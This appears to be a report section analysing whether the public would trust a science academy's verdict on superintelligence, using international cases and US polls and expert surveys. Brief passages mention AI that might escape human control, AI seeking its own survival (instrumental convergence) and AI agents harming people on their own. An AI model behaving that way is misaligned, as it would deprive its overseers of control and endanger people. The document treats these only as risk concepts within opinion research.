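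Leaving the state should in principle make an academy more independent, but Akira Mori, a member of the Science Council of Japan, feared it would make the Council less so, because it might have to be more attentive to the government's wishes to secure its budget. The law also sets up a committee in the Cabinet Office to give opinions on how the Council evaluates its own work, according to an official outline from Japanese Law Translation. Six former presidents of the Council deplored the law, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025), an outlet with links to the Japanese Communist Party. The Council itself was more diplomatic, promising to prepare for the new system and stay in touch with the government.

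Removing six of 105 people would hardly change the outcome of most studies. But it could lead people to discount any verdict that suited the government, so a prime minister who hoped to gain credibility from a friendlier academy would gain less.

### China: an academy that belongs to the state

Chinese people usually report high trust in their institutions, and surveys that ask directly about the government tend to find over 90% in favor. This trust may not extend to science, since East Asia was among the regions with the lowest trust on Wellcome's map, though a regional result doesn't show how much of that comes from China. Even a very high figure would be hard to interpret, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences belongs to the state, and a person who calls it untrustworthy is criticizing the state to a stranger.

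The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured this kind of caution with list experiments. Half of the respondents see a few harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which respondents they are. The researchers estimated support for the Communist Party at between 50% and 70%. Some people may have been cautious even then, so the true figure could be lower.

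Researchers can't simply subtract the same amount from Chinese trust in scientists, because calling scientists incompetent is surely safer than calling the Party incompetent. But disputing an official verdict on a matter the leadership cared about would be closer to criticizing the Party, so polite agreement with that verdict would be weak evidence that people believed it.

Disagreement with official positions is better evidence of Chinese public opinion than agreement, because people have little reason to fake it. The government had approved the safety of some genetically modified crops, and in 2013 dozens of members of China's two national academies for science and engineering urged it to allow commercial planting of modified rice. Yet in a nationwide survey of about 2,000 people published in 2018, 47% had a negative view of genetically modified food and 12% a positive one. About one in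 seven thought it was a form of bioterrorism aimed at China. State backing evidently doesn't guarantee that the Chinese public will believe assurances that something is safe.

The figures do not show whether people rejected the academicians because of their ties to the state, and Americans rejected similar verdicts from a private academy.

### Joint statements

Academies can try to overcome national suspicion by issuing joint statements. In June 2005, 11 academies told G8 leaders that the threat of climate change was clear and urged them to act promptly. The signatories included the NAS, the Royal Society, the Leopoldina, the Science Council of Japan and the Chinese and Russian academies, which were unlikely to share a political agenda.

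The academies had agreed on the science and on a few sentences about policy, but the agreement broke down over the press release. In it, the Royal Society attacked President Bush's climate policy and accused his administration of ignoring the NAS. Bruce Alberts, then president of the NAS, complained that the Royal Society had misrepresented his academy's work and undone much of the effort that had gone into the joint text.

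In 2004 the Russian Academy of Sciences told President Putin that the Kyoto Protocol lacked a scientific basis. Russia ratified the protocol that autumn, and the academy signed the joint statement with 10 other academies the following summer. It may have reconsidered the evidence, or it may have followed the government. If it followed the government, its signature does not add to the scientific support from the other 10.

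There is no good measure of how the statement affected public opinion. The climate experiment in 27 countries gives a rough idea of what such a message could do, because its participants read about climate scientists in general, most of whom would have been from other countries. The experiment raised belief in human-caused climate change about as much as the American one did. So an international consensus can persuade people a little, at least when nobody draws attention to the scientists' nationality.

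### When official bodies disagree

Expert bodies that assess the same risk can reach opposite conclusions in good faith. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, a common weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found it unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The cancer agency relied on published studies and considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers.

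Few people who heard both verdicts would have known this. They could choose the one they preferred. Over a million Europeans signed a petition for a ban, but the EU renewed its approval in 2017 and again in 2023.

Two academies could easily differ over superintelligence in the same way, if one accepted AI companies' internal test results and the other refused to rely on anything it couldn't publish. Their governments would also have an interest in the answer. If the NAS called a system unsafe and the Chinese academy called it safe, Americans might conclude that China wanted to press ahead, and Chinese readers might conclude that America wanted to hold China back.

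### Persuading another country's public

In experiments in 2020, Americans were less willing to take a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine if it came from China than if it came from the United States. This suggests that Americans would initially be less likely to trust a finding of safety if it came from Chinese scientists. The evidence is indirect, though, because respondents may have been worried about quality control in foreign factories.

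Japan asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review its plan to release treated water from the Fukushima plant. This case is a closer parallel to a verdict on superintelligence, because neighboring countries would share any risk. The agency's task force included experts from 11 countries, among them China and South Korea. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment.

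South Korea's government accepted that conclusion, but most citizens weren't reassured. In a Gallup Korea poll shortly before the report, 78% were worried that the water would contaminate the sea and seafood, and about three quarters were still worried in polls taken after the release began in August.

China rejected the conclusion. Its expert on the task force complained that the IAEA had rushed the report. His seat there gave him a better platform for his objections but did not commit his government to anything. China banned all Japanese seafood on the day the release began. It began to lift the ban in June 2025 but stopped the imports again that November, days after Japan's prime minister had angered it with remarks about Taiwan. The official reason was that the water needed more monitoring.

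## Whom the public would believe about superintelligence

Americans tell pollsters that scientists should have a large say in whether anyone builds superintelligence. Democrats and Republicans also worry about AI in similar numbers, which isn't true of climate change. Both findings look promising for an academy. But people think worse of AI scientists than of other scientists, and by the autumn of 2026 the parties disagreed substantially about how fast AI should develop.

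### A poll by supporters of a ban

The most detailed poll on the subject comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban proposed in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute published the results three days before it launched the Statement.

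In the survey reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly outdo the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. This was fairly balanced, but they also read that many researchers think such AI could follow within months or weeks of AI that merely matches human experts. If the survey followed the order of the published results, people then rated dangers such as human extinction before giving their overall view. Both the statement about timing and this question order could have made them more cautious.

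The table shows their overall views, as percentages of all adults. "Expert-level AI" means systems that work on their own and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks.

| When should companies develop it? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 30 |
| Only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40 | 34 |
| Somewhere in between | 22 | 16 |
| Through normal business, or as fast as possible | 17 | 16 |

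The institute's headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who never want superhuman AI with the 34% who would wait for proof. Only the 34% set a condition that a "safe" verdict could meet. Even if all of them believed the academy and joined the 16% who already want development to proceed, only half the country would clearly support building superhuman AI. Some of those who fit none of these groups might also support it, but that would still fall far short of the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement requires.

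Even 34% may be too high. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the condition once as "scientific agreement" that the technology is safe and elsewhere as proof. A cautious person could accept that a committee of scientists agrees without thinking it has proved anything.

Many respondents also seem to have liked most of the policies the pollster offered. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, regulating AI like medicines had about as much, and an immediate pause until AI is proven safe had 64%. But regulating AI like software was more popular than the pause. Many people must have supported several of these approaches at once, so the 64% who supported a pause weren't all firmly committed to pausing.

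Later polls found similar caution, which suggests that the institute's choice of questions didn't create it. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% of adults wanted US companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The 30% is close to the institute's 34%, although "powerful AI" covers much more than superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

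The same firm that polled for the institute surveyed 1,000 registered voters a year later. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Nobody seems to have asked those opponents whether an academy's finding would change their minds.

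### Scientists first, but which scientists?

The institute's poll also asked who should decide whether and how companies develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations came first, with national regulators a very close second, followed by independent scientific organizations and then AI companies. About half of adults favored one of the two kinds of scientific organization.

The National Academy of Sciences belongs with the independent organizations, which came third, because it isn't an international body. It would also have a narrower job than the one people were asked about, since it would judge the risk and Congress would decide on a ban.

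People could name several sources they would trust for guidance on AI safety, and 69% named international bodies or AI researchers at universities or nonprofits. But one in five adults trusted nobody. Bryson Gillette found that this was more common among people who had never used AI (35%), Republican women (31%), people very concerned about AI's long-term effects (30%) and conservatives (29%).

Trusting nobody was also most common among people who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, who are the people a "safe" verdict would have to persuade. If one in five of the 34% of adults who would wait for proof trust nobody, the academy could satisfy only about 27% of adults (0.8 × 34), and the real figure is probably lower.

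A survey by RAND, a research organization, looks less encouraging for any institution. In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*) asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above". The other choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and no oversight.

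Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That may be right for some people, but most respondents did have firm views about oversight. When asked how important it is to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78% chose six or higher on a scale up to 10, and 48% chose ten. It seems at least as likely that many of those who answered "none of the above" meant it literally.

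The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. RAND asked who should run AI systems, while the institute asked who should decide whether to build them. RAND's options also didn't include a scientific body, so anyone who wanted an academy in charge had to pick something else or reject the whole list. People who chose a form of oversight mostly preferred the two kinds of partnership, which suggests they were wary of giving control to any single government or company.

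Support for international oversight also varied with people's concerns. Those who considered monitoring more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, while those more concerned about China leading in AI leaned toward the US government or private firms. An international panel might therefore appeal most to people who already want strict oversight.

### What people think of AI scientists

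A panel on superintelligence would need AI researchers, and the public thinks less of them than of other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared the public's opinions of three groups of scientists, using the 13 Annenberg questions about science's credibility, prudence and other qualities. The table shows some of the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is always more favorable. The last row is liberals' average score minus conservatives'.

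| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Don't create unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Overcome their biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Liberal–conservative gap, all 13 questions | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

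Walter and his co-authors attribute AI scientists' poor ratings mainly to a perceived lack of prudence, because their lowest score was for creating unintended consequences. But AI scientists trailed scientists in general by more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52). People think AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists but doubt that they are careful or trustworthy, qualities that matter for a panel judging whether a dangerous technology is safe.

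The parties might agree about AI scientists. Political ideology accounted for only 2% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists. Conservatives and liberals held similar opinions because neither group thought highly of AI scientists. The gap between them had narrowed from 0.48 points in February 2024 to 0.28 a year later. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet".

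The questions did not define "AI scientists", and many people may have pictured employees of OpenAI or Google. In the institute's poll, university researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety. People might therefore trust a panel of professors more than these scores suggest, as long as they knew where its members worked.

### Do the parties still agree about AI?

In October 2025, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally worried about AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in which 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI would be highly risky for society. Similar shares, 27% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans, rated its benefits highly.

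Worry about AI was only weakly related to how much authority people thought science deserved. Among those who thought it deserved little, 53% saw AI as a high risk to society, compared with 48% of those who thought it deserved a lot. An "unsafe" verdict from an academy would therefore match what many people who distrust science already believe. They could agree with the verdict without trusting the academy, and might reject a different one.

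Polls from 2026 still show agreement on some questions, but not on others. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is highly risky for society | Oct 2025 | 49 | 47 | 2 |
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | Jun 2026 | 88 | 83 | 5 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | Sep 2026 | 80 | 73 | 7 |
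| AI is developing too fast | Sep 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Trump is handling AI policy well | Sep 2026 | 4 | 40 | 36 |

The off-switch figures come from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, which is based on a poll by a think tank that studies public opinion on advanced AI. The poll also found that 82% of likely voters thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. These figures are probably somewhat high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Most voters in the same poll preferred measures for deploying AI safely to an outright ban, according to AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

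*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a 22-point gap between the parties over the speed of development, which is the clearest sign of a divide. The figure comes from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. The gap is almost as wide as the one in Pew's question about confidence in scientists, but much narrower than the 54-point gap over whether humans cause global warming. Even so, most Republicans agreed that AI was moving too fast, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

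The partisan difference may have more to do with China than with the danger itself. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead.

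The parties have also moved apart over AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of these companies in 2024, according to the Axios Harris Poll, but that by 2026 Republicans' views had improved and Democrats' had become very unfavorable. Liberals thought slightly better of AI scientists than conservatives did in early 2025, but that gap could eventually disappear or even reverse if people judge AI scientists by the companies many of them work for.

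Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. Three polls in September 2026 produced three different results:

- Registered voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better, by 42% to 29%, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).
- Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
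- The AP-NORC poll found the Democrats ahead by only 23% to 21%, while 39% of adults trusted neither party.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the questions were asked. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, so people without a strong opinion may have named the party they usually support.

Republican voters don't seem to have adopted Trump's position on AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. While 73% put safety ahead of innovation themselves, 28% thought he did. Many may not know what his policy is. If so, they could still follow him once he made it clear, for example by attacking an academy's verdict.

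### What politicians have done

Congress hasn't divided neatly by party over AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. That September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to submit their systems to a federal evaluation program. The Sanders–Casar ban, by contrast, came only from members who caucus with the Democrats.

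On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to voluntary safety measures, including third-party assessments of their models, instead of new federal rules. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), he opposes slowing AI's expansion because he fears losing the lead over China. But many candidates from both parties campaigned against that expansion in the midterm elections.

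Most voters seem to want more than voluntary measures. The day after Trump's announcement, Quinnipiac reported that 86% of adults supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed AI development. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) describes a similar result from an October Reuters/Ipsos poll.

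Scientists have begun to assess AI's risks through international panels, the kind of body Americans ranked first in the institute's poll. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, brings together about 100 experts and summarizes the evidence without declaring AI safe or unsafe. The United States backed the first edition, which the experts had mostly written while Joe Biden was president. In February 2026, it declined to back the second.

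The same month, the United Nations General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 members to a new scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach by the UN. The administration objected to the UN's role in AI before the panel had reported any findings. A verdict from such a panel might please the half of Americans who want scientific organizations to decide, but the federal government would probably oppose it from the start.

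Nobody seems to have published a poll on how many Americans have heard of either panel. The number is probably small, since most people know little about their own national academy.

### Who would gain or lose

No academy has ruled on superintelligence, so people's interests and existing opinions are the only guide to how they would react to either verdict. AI companies and their investors would lose most directly from an "unsafe" verdict, and Trump would lose part of an economic program built around AI. Patients might also wait longer for new treatments. In the institute's poll, 58% of adults thought ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

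People who fear for their jobs would probably welcome the verdict. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the highway around the clock. He could lose his job without superintelligence, but he might still see a ban as protection. Some of the 72% of Americans who would oppose a new data center in their community might see it that way too.

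An "unsafe" verdict would suit a large part of the public and threaten a smaller, more powerful group. The White House would have a motive to attack the academy and experience in doing so. It would probably talk more about China than about the evidence, because Republican voters already agree with Trump that staying ahead of China is important. If they disliked a ban for that reason, some could come to doubt the danger too, through solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed solution.

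A "safe" verdict would help the companies and the president, and disappoint most of the people who now worry about AI. Democrats might be especially suspicious, because they dislike AI companies and almost none of them approve of Trump's AI policy. If the academy called superintelligence safe while the administration was threatening its funds, many Democrats could reasonably wonder whether it had given in to pressure. Republican leaders might praise the academy, which would be unusual, but most Republicans also put safety ahead of innovation and would have doubts too.

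If a science academy judged superintelligence safe, the usual partisan gap in trust could shrink, partly because Democrats would trust the academy less. The gap could also reverse. If the academy judged it unsafe, the usual gap would more likely remain, with Democrats accepting the finding and Republicans divided between their own worries and their party's leaders.

Not all of these groups would behave so predictably. Claims Journal reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has promised to slow development of the most advanced models and called for stricter safeguards. An AI company that had publicly warned about the risks would find it awkward to dismiss an "unsafe" verdict, even one that cost it money.

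People might also reject a "safe" verdict because it didn't address the risk that worries them most. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A panel could find that engineers can control a superintelligence and still not address who would give it orders.

### How critics could use the experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI research or engineering and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw advanced AI as a tool that people can control, and those in the other as an agent that might escape control.

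Opponents of an "unsafe" verdict could accurately quote the 43% of experts who agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and opponents of a "safe" verdict could do the same with the 77% who agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about those risks. At least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both statements (43 + 77 − 100 = 20).

Critics could also predict a panel's conclusion from its membership. When rating their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 to 5, industry researchers averaged 3.57 and AI safety researchers averaged 1.57. If an academy appointed many people from companies, those who feared superintelligence could complain before the panel met that it would reach a "safe" verdict, and companies could make the opposite complaint about a panel with many safety researchers.

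Field found that the least concerned experts also tended to know the least about AI safety. Of the whole group, 63% knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Defenders of an "unsafe" verdict could argue that the doubters hadn't studied the problem. The doubters could answer that safety researchers knew slightly less about some parts of machine learning and chose their field because they were already worried.

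This survey is weak evidence about experts as a whole. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the respondents included 10 safety researchers and 18 people from industry. The survey is also out of date. Field published it in January 2025, when 42% of respondents still thought AI that could outdo the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Experts may agree more now, but an academy would need a larger and newer survey to show it.

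Critics would find it easier to attack ties to AI companies than to dispute the science. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and only 3% had a lot. John Jumper of Google DeepMind is a member of the NAS, so critics could easily point to a connection even if he had no part in the study. If the study reached a "safe" verdict, opponents would probably say that the industry had cleared its own product.

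An academy could exclude everyone with a financial interest in AI companies from its panel, but the panel would still need the companies' test results, because the companies hold much of the evidence about their most advanced systems. People who distrust the companies might distrust those results too. The companies could also say that the panel hadn't understood the technology while refusing to share information that might have helped it understand.
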